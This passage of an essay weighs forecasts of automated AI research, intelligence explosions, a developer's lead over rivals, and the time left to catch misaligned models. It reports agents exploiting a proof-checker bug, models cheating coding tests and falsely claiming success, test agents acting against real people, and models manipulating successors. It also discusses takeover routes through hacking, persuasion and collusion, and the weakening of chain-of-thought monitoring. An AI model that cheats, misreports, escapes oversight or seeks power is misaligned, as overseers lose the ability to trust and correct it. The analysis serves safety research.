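This result is compatible with estimates of r above 1, which imply acceleration only under full automation. In the calculation above, a 1% gain in software efficiency brings only about 0.56% more research effort, because people still do much of the research. If r were 1.4, the strength of the loop would be about 0.8 today, and would rise to 1.4 under full automation, when a 1% gain in efficiency would bring 1% more research effort. It would pass 1 when the same gain brought about 0.7% more effort, which could happen while people were still doing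 some of the work. The loop could therefore become strong enough for acceleration without any change in r.

A different value of r can reverse the conclusion about the present. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate that efficiency grows tenfold a year, rather than threefold, when every stage of development is included. If research inputs still tripled, r would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall from 15% to about 7%. At 9%, the loop would already be just strong enough to sustain itself. But research inputs may also have more than tripled, since companies now spend much more compute on coding agents, and that would raise the threshold again. Anthropic's internal estimates of algorithmic progress would narrow the range considerably. METR saw them but could not publish them.

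## Do the slow-takeoff and fast-takeoff camps now agree?

In November 2026, METR's report on Anthropic led people on both sides of the takeoff debate to bring their forecasts forward. Christiano, who had made the best-known case for gradual progress, said superintelligence might be only a year away. Kokotajlo and his colleagues went back to expecting automated AI research in 2027, as in their story *AI 2027*. Both sides now expect AI progress to speed up markedly around the time AI can do all of AI research, but they agree on little beyond that.

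### Christiano's one chance in three

In Patel's podcast interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if AI companies do not slow down. He thought the risk of an AI takeover in that year was closer to 10% than to 1%. He put it significantly above 10% if companies press ahead without precautions that would slow them down.

Christiano had recently joined OpenAI's board, though he was speaking for himself. He wants companies to stop improving their algorithms until they can protect the results from theft, and said "I think they should stop that right now" (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*).

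Christiano has mostly changed his view of the timing, rather than converted to the fast side. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, thinks Christiano might have described much the same world in 2016, apart from the timing. In 2018, Christiano argued that a slightly worse AI would come before a very powerful one, but he set no minimum time between them.

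His new forecast is harder to reconcile with his earlier view of the economy. He expected weaker systems to transform the world first, with output doubling over four years before it first doubled in one. If superintelligence arrived in late 2027 and output then doubled within a year, without a four-year doubling first, the takeoff would be fast by his own definition. That scenario would also roughly match Yudkowsky's 2021 prediction that output would stay on trend until very late.

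### Cotra, Davidson and Greenblatt

Cotra called METR's report the most important update about AI risk in the last couple of years. She expects AI to speed up researchers more and more as it improves, and says a "naive" extrapolation of this pattern reaches superintelligence within a year. That forecast holds only if the acceleration compounds.

Davidson separates the date of full automation from the strength of the acceleration afterwards. The report changed his mind a lot about the date, because AI was already speeding up research more than he had realised. It changed his mind only moderately about whether progress would then keep accelerating until superintelligence. He was surprised by how much extra research labour Anthropic had apparently gained while its models' scores rose by about two years' worth of progress. But he still finds it plausible that a shortage of compute would limit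 the speed-up to several times today's pace, and he writes that an intelligence explosion is "far from inevitable".

In April, Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, had already roughly doubled his estimate of the chance of full automation by the end of 2028, to a little under 30%. He gave the new figure in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE is software engineering). He described his guesses as unstable.

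His argument that full automation would greatly speed up progress starts from a thought experiment. In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland imagine an AI company with fewer researchers and less time than today's companies, but the same total compute. They argue that anyone who expects this company to make much less progress should expect a company with a large number of fast automated researchers to make much more. Like the similar argument by Chan and colleagues, this fails if the extra researchers would mostly be waiting for compute.

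### Kokotajlo, Yudkowsky and Soares

In August, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance that a superhuman AI researcher, the second milestone in his 2025 forecast, would arrive before 2029. He, Lifland, Halstead and their colleagues now all think such a system will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026). Their estimates of the chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually every task before 2028 range from 35% to 65%.

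METR's report was the biggest reason for the change. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI had made Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast. Even the most aggressive version of their own model had put the chance of that speed-up below 4%. They concluded that the model was wrong, but the error could instead be in the measurement.

Kokotajlo thinks people will probably lose control to misaligned AI within a couple of years unless AI companies slow down substantially. He belongs to the fast camp because he expects a short takeoff, but his scenario doesn't require a discontinuity. AI in his scenario gets better at research until it can do all of it, and then weaknesses such as needing far more data than people do disappear quickly.

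In September 2025, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at MIRI, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, whose title states their conclusion. They and four co-authors also wrote *The Problem*, a shorter, separate piece arguing that AI as general as a person will probably lead quickly to superintelligence. Its evidence includes the game of Go, where AI went within a year from never having won a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the best. Christiano had discounted Go as evidence in 2021 because so little money had gone into Go AI.

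*The Problem* makes five key points, and none of them is about the speed of takeoff. The central ones are that AI ability does not stop at the human level, that a superintelligence would very likely pursue the wrong goals, and that building one would therefore be lethal. All of these could be true even if takeoff lasted several years, so Yudkowsky and Soares could accept Christiano's account of how AI improves without giving up their conclusion.

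### What still divides them

One disagreement is over how much people can learn from weaker systems. Christiano thinks better scoring of models' work will help for the next few generations, and so will fixing reward hacks, where a model earns a high score without doing what its developers wanted. He doubts that any single current approach has more than a 50% chance of keeping a superintelligence under control, and hopes AI systems will find a solution during the intelligence explosion. *The Problem* concludes that human extinction is the expected result of building superintelligence with anything like the field's present understanding. On that view, more practice with today's methods is worth much less than Christiano thinks.

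The two sides are closer on warnings. Continuous progress should produce more of them, but Christiano doubts that the companies have good enough risk assessment and governance to notice when things start to go wrong and respond properly. In 2021, Yudkowsky was similarly pessimistic about how people would use a warning.

The old camps are no longer a good guide to how much someone expects AI to change the world before it becomes dangerous. In an 80,000 Hours interview with Rob Wiblin, Greenblatt described a takeover in which the United States and China have each built a vast robot army before the robots suddenly seize power. People would already have seen AI transform industry and war. Christiano, from the same camp, thinks that a system trained entirely inside a data centre could already be too capable for people to compete with or control. If so, most people might see very little change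 before the danger arrived.

How far the acceleration goes depends on assumptions that nobody has tested well. Ron Bodkin shows how much one of them can matter in *AI Takeoff: Complex Tasks and Pacing* (2026), which adapts the AI Futures Project's model to distinguish two kinds of research judgement. One is predicting which results from small experiments will hold at full scale, which researchers can check. The other is telling whether a better test score reflects anything of real value, which is much harder to check. In the model, AI surpasses top experts at nearly everything in June 2027 if it improves equally fast at both, but not until February 2029 if it improves only a sixth as fast at the second.

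### Erdil's doubts

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, debated Kokotajlo on 27 November in Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026). Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. They agreed that the difference was not huge, since either probability is high enough that the world needs a plan.

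Erdil accepts that better AI can improve AI research, but he doubts that this loop would multiply progress many times over with a fixed stock of compute and a roughly fixed supply of real-world data. His median date for full automation is 2040. The forecast in Patel's 2025 interview with Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who had run Epoch AI together, was that AGI would take another three decades. Erdil, like the others, therefore seems to have moved to an earlier date, although AGI and full automation may not mean the same thing.

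Erdil's longer forecast goes with the view that AI progress needs growth across the economy as well as better research. A growing economy can build more chips and power stations, and businesses that use AI produce new data for it to learn from. Reed (2026) makes the related argument in *The Goodhart Singularity* that AI might automate AI research without becoming superintelligent in most other fields, because the data needed for those fields would come only from using AI throughout the economy.

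This is a good reason to doubt that AI would quickly surpass people at everything, but a weaker reason to doubt that it could become dangerous. An AI can practise programming and hacking inside a data centre without waiting for farms or hospitals to adopt it.

Epoch AI found that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted AI progress in 2025 about as well as those who expected it later, so past forecasts don't favour either side. The forecasts for 2027 should be more revealing. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence, while Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game on the online store Steam and control robots that do simple chores, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed.

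### Patel's change of mind

A year earlier, Patel had been closer to Erdil. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) called himself moderately bearish in the short term. AI companies were training their models in skills such as web browsing and using Excel one by one, and he could not see why they would bother if they were about to build an AI that learned as people do. Early in 2026, he would still have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. By 13 November, he expected it to arrive by 2030 and thought 2027 plausible.

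Progress in mathematics was a large part of the reason. Patel accepts that there is little evidence AI can ask profound questions or open up new fields of mathematics, but it solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability. He thinks the more limited ability it does have is worth even more in AI research. Mathematicians care about a hard problem mainly for the ideas that solving it produces, whereas an AI company mostly cares whether a new method makes its models better.

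He also cites METR's report and OpenAI's spending on AI. Over the summer of 2026, daily spending on coding agents by the tenth of OpenAI's researchers who used AI most rose from about $1,000 each to more than $7,000. The increase is evidence of how much the researchers value the agents, but not of how much faster the research went.

A reader who uses AI at work every day objected that he was seeing nothing like this. Patel replied that he had long argued that the models' weakness at learning limits their productivity, and that it would be naive to expect GPT-6 to automate all office work. He thinks AI research can speed up dramatically while most jobs change slowly. That position is consistent, but it would mean most people can't judge from their own work how close an intelligence explosion is.

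### Researchers and forecasters outside the debate

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025 about whether and how AI would automate AI research, and what the risks were. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself.

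But 16 of the 25 interviews included doubts about explosive growth on technical grounds, most often because of compute. At least 11 people must therefore have both ranked the risk among the most serious and expressed such doubts. One researcher at a leading AI company thought people were wrong to picture a process that somebody would one day switch on, because it seemed much more gradual to him. Many of these researchers seem to think the danger does not depend on a full intelligence explosion.

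Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. The company researchers cited what they had seen inside their companies. The difference could also arise because people who already believe in automated research are more likely to join these companies, because the companies have investors to impress, and because academics risk ridicule for raising the subject.

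The figure of 20 out of 25 is weak evidence about AI researchers in general. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and only 14% agreed to take part. They found some by searching for papers on "intelligence explosion" and similar terms, and others through a training programme for AI safety researchers or recommendations from earlier participants.

METR (2025) ran a pilot survey with the Forecasting Research Institute of eight people with experience in AI research or AI forecasting and ten "superforecasters", people with excellent records on general forecasting questions. They estimated the chance that effective compute would grow by as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. This would be a threefold acceleration, and it would have to begin by early 2027.

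| Question | AI experts (median) | Superforecasters (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Threefold acceleration before 2029 | 20% | 8% |
| The same, if AI beats human researchers at open-ended, month-long projects | 20.5% | 18% |
| Each of four extreme effects on society | Over 18% | Under 0.5% |

The two groups nearly agreed once they assumed that AI could do month-long projects, but only because the superforecasters changed their answer. They remained far apart on possible effects such as a disaster on the scale of COVID-19 or a doubling or halving of world energy use within a year. Assuming a tenfold acceleration did not close this gap. The groups may have been imagining quite different AI systems, since the experts generally took a threefold acceleration to imply AGI, while the superforecasters were split on this. The superforecasters also expected physical barriers and human intervention to prevent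 extreme effects.

There were only eighteen participants, and their estimates sometimes differed by several orders of magnitude, so the medians could easily have been different. The experts were also not a representative sample. Superforecasters are not always more sceptical about AI than experts. In a larger survey, Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median superforecaster expected AI to succeed at 80% of eight-hour software tasks by 2028, two years earlier than the median expert.

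### How independent is the agreement?

The forecasts that Cotra, Davidson, Patel and Kokotajlo's group changed in November all rely on METR's report, much of which Anthropic redacted, so they are not independent evidence. If the true acceleration was 1.3-fold rather than twofold, all of these forecasts would have to move back. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks many people were only catching up with what Anthropic and OpenAI had already been saying. He agrees with the direction of the changes, but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%.

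The forecasters also share models. Lifland and colleagues compare several methods, most of which give dates between early 2027 and mid-2028. But one is a model by Davidson, another extends Anthropic's figures on automation, and two use Anthropic staff's estimates of their productivity or METR's finding. Because these methods share so many inputs, their agreement mainly shows that the result does not depend on the details of any one calculation.

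Many of these people also work together. Cotra works at METR, and she thanks Greenblatt for help with her modelling and Kokotajlo and Lifland for comments. Greenblatt and Lifland published their thought experiment on the blog of Kokotajlo's group. Patel thanks Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, for working with him on large parts of his essay. Larsen and Greenblatt contributed to Toner, Beers and colleagues' *When AI Builds AI* (2026), a report on a workshop about automated AI research. People who exchange drafts can catch one another's mistakes, but an assumption the whole group finds natural may go unchallenged.

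Members of the community still reach different conclusions from the same material. Davidson thinks the evidence could support either side. Erdil helped produce some of the estimates of r that the case for an explosion relies on, but he remains unconvinced. Outside the community, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was also non-committal at the end of November. Its *Technical primer* describes the pace and extent of automation as uncertain and says progress could slow down as well as speed up.

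An investigation like METR's at another leading company would add much more to what METR found than further forecasts from the same people would, especially since Google DeepMind's own figures in October showed no significant speed-up.

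## Would faster AI research give one developer decisive power?

Even if one company's research soon runs at ten times today's pace, the classical argument requires two more premises to conclude that the company, or its AI, could overcome all opposition. The AI has to become superhuman at much more than AI research (premise 2), and the company has to get far enough ahead of its rivals (premise 3).

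### Could AI research speed up on its own?

AI research can accelerate even if AI improves more slowly at everything else. This is because the feedback loop needs only what Cunningham and colleagues call narrow capabilities, those that help find better algorithms. Better algorithms may also improve the broad capabilities that matter to the rest of the economy, but the loop would continue even if they didn't.

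The growth of broad capabilities depends on how much of each algorithmic gain carries over to them:

growth of broad capabilities = p × growth of algorithmic efficiency

Here p is the percentage gain in broad capabilities from a 1% gain in efficiency. If efficiency grows by 10% a month and p is 0.5, broad capabilities grow by 5% a month. If efficiency growth then doubles to 20% a month but p halves to 0.25, broad capabilities still grow by 5% a month. If p instead drops to 0.1, they grow by only 2% a month, so their growth slows while AI research speeds up.

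Cunningham and colleagues think p could fall because computers already beat people at many well-defined optimisation problems, while progress on other kinds of work may run short of data. They consider a narrow acceleration more likely than a broad one in the near term. It might settle old questions in mathematics and lead to new materials through computational chemistry, while messier fields advanced slowly.

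They admit that the clean division is a strong simplification. For instance, a system built to raise test scores might discover how to learn from very few examples while in use, which would help in nearly every field. They also think p has been roughly constant so far, at least for ability as the Epoch Capabilities Index measures it. But tests are easier to write for work that somebody can mark, so the index could miss this kind of split.

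### The case that research ability spreads

Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind make a stronger case for breadth in *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a paper on how AI might get from human level to superintelligence. By their definition, a superintelligence must outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with 2010 technology, and must do so in at most a tenth of the time. It must also do this in virtually every field, which rules out systems like AlphaGo that are superhuman at one thing.

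No single copy of the AI would have to be a genius. Even if AI stopped improving at about the level of a competent person, companies could run millions of copies and divide problems among them, as a large organisation does with its staff. Unlike people, each copy could pass on exactly what it had learned to all the others. A developer could also give one copy many lifetimes of simulated practice in a specialty and then duplicate it.

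The developer could assign its automated researchers to any subject. Keeping up the pace of improvement in computer chips takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s, and training that many people takes years. Genewein and colleagues estimate that a company could multiply its number of automated researchers by 20 within hours by taking chips away from other work, or within weeks by installing more. If effective compute keeps growing about tenfold a year, then after about fifteen months, running 18 times as many would cost no more than running the original number did at the start. They conclude that automation might raise research output in all fields by far more than the growing difficulty of research lowers it. The estimate covers only the thinking, and automated researchers would still have to run experiments and collect data.

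This is a good argument that research labour could become abundant everywhere, but a weaker one that AI would be good at every kind of research. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, used one basic design to teach itself chess, shogi and Go at a superhuman level, but each of those games has exact rules and a clear winner. Nobody has an equally reliable way to score general intelligence above the human level. Genewein and colleagues call this the Evaluation Problem. Without a reliable score, a self-improving system could improve at little besides passing tests.

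In one study, a group of AI agents had to prove increasingly hard mathematical conjectures. One agent discovered a bug in the automatic proof checker that let it swap a problem for a trivial one, and the trick spread quickly through the group. Some of the other agents reported the cheating and eventually staged a boycott, but they had no power to stop it.

Another possible limit is that AI learns mostly from concepts that people have already worked out. Genewein and colleagues imagine training a modern model on as much text as today's models get, but with only pre-Newtonian science. They think the model would be highly unlikely to reason its way to general relativity, since it would lack calculus, universal gravitation and electromagnetism. People acquired these concepts through centuries of observation and experiment. If AI has to do the same, its understanding of the world can grow only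 as fast as experiments allow, though large groups of AI systems might still achieve much more than any person.

So premise 2 is plausible, but faster AI research does not guarantee it. A bid for power may also require less than the premise claims, since an AI that had become superhuman only at programming and related work could still be a formidable hacker.

### From ability to power

Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that capability differs from power. An AI might be able to run a power station better than its operators, but it has no power over the station until somebody connects it and lets it make decisions. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they describe a long causal chain between better AI and its effects on society, and say that both the benefits and the risks arise when people deploy it.

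Narayanan's slides, also called *AI as Normal Technology*, divide this chain into invention, innovation and diffusion. Language models are an invention, and a code editor with one built in is an innovation. Diffusion begins when individuals use such products to make simple apps, and continues as people adapt their activities to the technology. Faster AI research would speed up invention, but the later stages also depend on customers, managers and regulators. In Wladawsky-Berger's (2025) summary of the essay, people and organisations would keep most of the control, and directing AI would make up a growing share of human work.

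*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, notes that earlier general-purpose technologies took decades to transform economies. It also cites the political scientist Jeffrey Ding's finding that past technological revolutions favoured the great powers that spread a new technology most widely through their economies, not necessarily those that pioneered it. On this view, a country could build superintelligence first and still lose the competition.

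People have taken up AI unusually quickly. According to the *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025), 40% of employees in the United States said they used it at work, up from 20% in 2023, and the internet took about five years to spread as far as AI did in two. The economic effects are harder to find. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom reported that AI had made no difference to their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect this result, but so would someone who thought AI had improved mostly at narrow tasks, so the survey is not evidence for one explanation over the other.

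The argument works best for uses of AI that need the consent of many people, such as treating patients or running factories, but someone who wanted power could concentrate on uses that need very little consent.

Hacking is the clearest example, because the victims' computers are already in place and the attacker doesn't need their consent. The developers of the Firefox browser publish the code for a security fix before the update reaches users, so an attacker can study the fix to find the flaw. *Open-weight models*, Epoch AI's list of its research on the subject, includes an October 2026 report in which GLM 5.3, a model anyone can download, turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases of Firefox. Each attack cost roughly $1,000 and required only one click from the user.

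AI helps defenders as well. Genewein and colleagues mention an OpenAI project in which AI found and drafted repairs for nearly a thousand flaws in the core of the Linux operating system. But a repair protects only the people who install it, so defence, unlike attack, depends on adoption. An attacker who broke into computers could steal secrets or shut down services, but would still have to turn that damage into lasting control of a country.

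Using AI for persuasion might also require little adoption if the targets are a few powerful people. Chan and colleagues suggest that those with secret access to the best systems could use them to persuade key decision-makers. This ability has not been demonstrated, and a minister or general who knows that such systems exist may become harder to persuade.

Military research falls in between. A defence ministry can adopt AI for research without waiting for millions of customers, and it may face fewer outside regulators. It can use a new computer program almost at once, but new aircraft or missiles still need materials, factories and tests. As Genewein and colleagues point out, even a superintelligence would need time and energy to build things.

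International competition could shorten some of these delays. dkalish, in *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, expects the pursuit of profit and the race between the United States and China to overcome obstacles. Genewein and colleagues cite a similar argument that states which refuse a technology that would increase their power tend to lose influence to states that adopt it. Narayanan and Kapoor's case is therefore a strong objection to the idea that better AI would quickly transform the whole economy, but a weaker one to the idea that a few people could quickly do great harm with it.

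### What a four-month lead could become

The leading developers are currently close together. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, had lagged the best closed models by an average of four months since January. A four-month lead would matter much more if it allowed one company to speed up before its rivals.

In this example, a company automates its research and immediately starts to progress ten times as fast. Its rival is four months behind and continues at the old pace until it reaches the same point, when it also speeds up tenfold. The table shows progress in months at today's pace, measured from the level at which research speeds up.

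| Months since the leader sped up | Leader's progress | Rival's progress | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −4 | 4 |
| 1 | 10 | −3 | 13 |
| 2 | 20 | −2 | 22 |
| 4 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| 6 | 60 | 20 | 40 |
| 12 | 120 | 80 | 40 |

The gap grows by nine months every month until the rival speeds up, and then stays at 40 months. That is slightly longer than the time between the releases of GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5.5 in April 2026. If the rival never sped up, the gap would grow to 112 months within a year.

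Common measures of the gap could fail to show any of this. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, distinguishes a backward-looking gap (how long ago the leader had the rival's present ability) from a forward-looking gap (how long the rival will take to reach the leader's present ability). People usually report the backward-looking gap. In the example, that gap is four months in every row of the table, even when the rival would need forty months at its old pace to catch up.

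The right starting gap depends on the rival and the measure used. Epoch AI put the lag of open models at six to seven months for hacking and related skills in October 2026. It has also found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen. If the gap in the example started at seven months, it would level off at seventy months.

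The closest rivals are probably nearer than that. In Epoch AI's data from May, OpenAI's best generally available model scored about 159 points on the Capabilities Index, while the best from Google and Anthropic scored between 156 and 157. The uncertainty ranges overlapped, and the difference was less than half the eight-point average gap between open and closed models. If the nearest rival were one month behind, its lag would level off at ten months. But these comparisons leave out the models that companies keep for their own use, which would matter most in an automated laboratory.

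### What would shrink the lead

Theft could quickly shrink the leader's advantage. If the rival stole the leader's method of automating research after one month and sped up tenfold at once, the gap would stay at 13 months instead of growing to 40. If it stole the leader's newest system, it could catch up. Publication would have the same effect, and so might an employee who took the important ideas to a rival.

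Methods have spread fast so far. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, August 2026) judged the open models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of many of the programming and agent tasks behind Anthropic's rapid revenue growth. One way to catch up is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. But a company in the middle of an intelligence explosion might not release its best systems, leaving its rivals nothing to distil, so the recent rate of diffusion may be a poor guide to the rate during an acceleration. Better protection against theft, which Christiano wants companies to have before they improve their algorithms further, would also help the leader stay ahead.

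A rival that automates its own research can stop the gap from growing, as in the table, but only if it has enough hardware to match the leader's pace. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers Minimax and Zhipu AI combined. Suppose the rival in the example has fewer chips and can speed up its research only fivefold. After the fourth month, the gap still grows by five months each month, reaching eighty months by the end of the year. The leader might also earn more from its better products and buy more chips. Cunningham and colleagues warn that if AI progress accelerated, even small differences in technical skill could become large differences in power.

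The lead would also shrink if the acceleration ended early, for example because the easier ideas ran out. Suppose it ends for each company after 20 months' worth of progress. The leader makes that progress in two months, then returns to its old pace with a 22-month lead. The lead stays at 22 months until the rival speeds up at the end of the fourth month. Two months later, the rival has also made 20 months' worth of progress and the leader has made 24, so the lead is back to four months.

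In that case the leader would be far ahead for only a few months. Such a brief lead would matter most in areas that need little adoption. It would be worth little in medicine or manufacturing, where adoption can take years, but it might be long enough to break into a rival's computers and copy or sabotage its research.

Even a lasting forty-month lead might not be decisive. A company with sole access to GPT-5.5 in early 2023 would have had much better programmers than its competitors and could have made a lot of money, but it is hard to see how it could have defeated a state with nuclear weapons. The United States had nuclear weapons four years before the Soviet Union and did not gain control of the world. The next forty months of AI progress could matter more than the last forty, because they would start from systems that can already do research. How much more depends on how wide a range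 of tasks those systems can do and what they can do without factories or willing users.

### Would people or the AI take power?

Either an AI system or the people who control it could hold what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage. The people would need systems that follow orders, including illegal ones. An AI acting for itself would have to be misaligned and able to act on its goals before anybody stopped it.

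People would start from a much better position because they might already own data centres, hold public office or command soldiers, and could order an organisation to adopt AI instead of waiting for it to spread. Cunningham and colleagues warn that rapid technological change could temporarily give political elites more power, which they could use to capture institutions. The courts and legislatures that normally restrain a government may have no comparable AI. A government would not need to be ahead of every foreign developer to overcome them, and a lead of a few months might be enough if it used the time to make its control permanent.

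Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to stay in control, but that does not rule this out, because the people in control could be very few. The need for wide adoption would still be an obstacle. Until AI could do their jobs, many of which involve physical work, soldiers and officials could obstruct the plan by refusing to cooperate. Opponents with access to other companies' models could also use them to expose the plan or organise resistance.

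An AI system has no legal authority, and its operators can switch off its computers. To take control, it would have to get past those operators by hacking or persuasion, or people would have to hand control over. Genewein and colleagues think commercial pressure encourages companies to hand it over, since human supervision is slow and expensive. But an AI takeover would not require one developer to be far ahead. If several companies had built misaligned systems of similar ability, the systems might act together, or one might spread through many organisations' computers. A close race could even make this more likely, if it led companies to spend less time checking their systems.

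The argument from a growing lead therefore supports concern about people seizing power more than concern about an AI doing so. A growing lead could give a small group a large advantage over everybody else, even if the AI has no faults. For an AI to take power, its developers must also have failed to notice or correct a problem with its goals, and a lead over other companies doesn't show that they have. More obedient systems would reduce the danger from the AI, but they would also be more useful to anyone who wanted to seize power with them.

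## Would people still have time to find and correct misaligned systems?

Automated AI research gives more support to premise 4 of the classical argument, that people would have little warning and no room for trial and error, because it could leave them short of time even if AI ability never jumps. It does not directly support premise 5, that the system would be misaligned and have reason to hide it, because faster research does not by itself give an AI bad goals.

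### Where misaligned goals come from

Whether a model is misaligned depends on how its developers train it. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) trained versions of a model on different collections of text. One collection left out discussion of AI, while others had extra text about AI behaving badly or behaving well. The models then answered multiple-choice questions, including one that offered a chance to secure "continuity of purpose across AI generations" in a successor. Models that had seen the extra text about well-behaved AI rarely gave misaligned answers, whichever stage of training the text came in. Multiple-choice answers are weak evidence of how a model would act, but the experiment suggests that changing the training text can raise or lower misalignment even if the pace of research stays the same.

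Premise 5 therefore needs its own evidence, and so far there is some limited evidence for it. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026), a paper from AISI, cites the companies' own figures for impossible coding tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. These figures show that developers don't yet get exactly the behaviour they intend. But the classical argument requires a model that conceals a lasting goal, which goes far beyond cheating where developers can catch it.

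Speed can still raise the risk indirectly. Suppose superintelligence is ten generations of models away, and each new generation has a 5% chance of containing a serious fault that its developers miss. The chance that they miss at least one is about 40%, whether the ten generations take ten years or one. If hurrying makes developers miss such faults twice as often, that chance rises to about 65%.

### A three-month test at ten times the pace

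Suppose a safety team needs three months to find out whether a model behaves honestly on long tasks. If research at the company moved ten times faster than it does today, the company would make what is now 30 months of progress before the result arrived.

In March 2024, Claude Opus 3 could complete software tasks that take people about four minutes, according to Anthropic. Two years later, Claude Opus 4.6 could complete twelve-hour tasks. A study of Opus 3's honesty would have been a poor guide to Opus 4.6.

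To keep its results as current as they are today, the team would have to finish in about nine days. AI could write the tests and run many of them at once, so much of the work might fit into that time. But a test of how an agent behaves over a month of work would still take a month, unless the agent also worked faster. The company could hold back its next model until the results were in, but it would have to choose to slow down.

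Correcting a problem takes time too. In August 2026, AISI reported that AI agents in one of its cybersecurity tests had taken sustained action against real people, which was outside their task. It paused its riskiest tests, tightened the agents' internet access, added live monitoring and reassessed how it designs the tests. It resumed most of its testing around the start of October, according to *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026). One to two months is quick for a public body, but if AI progress were ten times faster, AI would advance as much in that time as it now does in ten to twenty months. AISI was also only making its tests more secure, and did not have to change how the agents behave.

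Testers were short of time even before any tenfold acceleration. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), some said that they were getting far less time to study models before release and that rising compute costs made the studies harder to afford.

### Seeing less of the work

As AI does more of the research, fewer people know in detail what it did. One Anthropic employee said they hadn't written any code for about five months. Another described days when "everything breaks and I don't understand why".

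AI review can keep code under scrutiny even when people spend less time checking it. Anthropic has a version of Claude check every proposed change to its code, and calculated that this would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its chatbot's website. The engineers who wrote that code had missed them. AI review is less reassuring for catching misalignment, because the reviewer may have the same faults as the AI that wrote the code.

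Outsiders may see even less than employees. Of the 25 researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed, 17 expected companies or governments to increasingly keep systems that are good at AI research for their own use. The most common reason was that releasing such a system would help competitors. The need for revenue, which came up in ten interviews, is a reason to release them. If the 17 are right, customers and independent researchers would have no chance to notice faults in the systems building the next generation.

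Developers also rely on reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. A second model can check it for signs of trouble. This kind of oversight is getting harder. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that AISI, testing models before their release, found that many of the properties that let people catch a model doing something undesirable are weakening, some of them faster than the institute had expected in May.

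OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) measured how well models can reason without writing anything down and how well they can control what their written reasoning contains. Models that are better at predicting text tend to be better at unwritten reasoning, and reinforcement learning can give models more control over their written reasoning. The researchers call both measures imperfect, but they expect models to become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as the models become more intelligent.

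So oversight could weaken through ordinary progress, without any model trying to hide anything, and faster research would bring this sooner. Weaker oversight would not be evidence that models' goals are getting worse. Mills (2026), in *AI models are becoming unknowable*, suggests that models may be getting safer while also getting harder to monitor. The difficulty of monitoring them makes any gain in safety harder to confirm.

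### Models that help to train their successors

A fault in one model matters less if developers can replace that model with a better one. They lose some of this protection if the faulty model helps to build its replacement. *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI* (2026), a catalogue of risks, describes a deliberate form of this called "successor system manipulation", in which a model acts to influence how people develop, train, evaluate or deploy future AI systems so that its own goals outlast it. A model that produces training data could pass on a tendency that ordinary tests don't reveal, and the next model could pass it on again.

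Anthropic has already tried an arrangement in which this could happen. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. They wanted to make Opus 4.8 better aligned, but the experiment also shows that a weaker model can strongly influence a stronger one's behaviour.

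The influence can also do harm by accident. Bowkis and colleagues consider a plan in which people check that one generation of AI researchers is safe, those researchers help gather the evidence that the next generation is safe, and so on up to superintelligence. They set aside sabotage and assume that every AI researcher is doing its job. The plan could still fail, because a mistake at one stage can put a misaligned model to work on the next.

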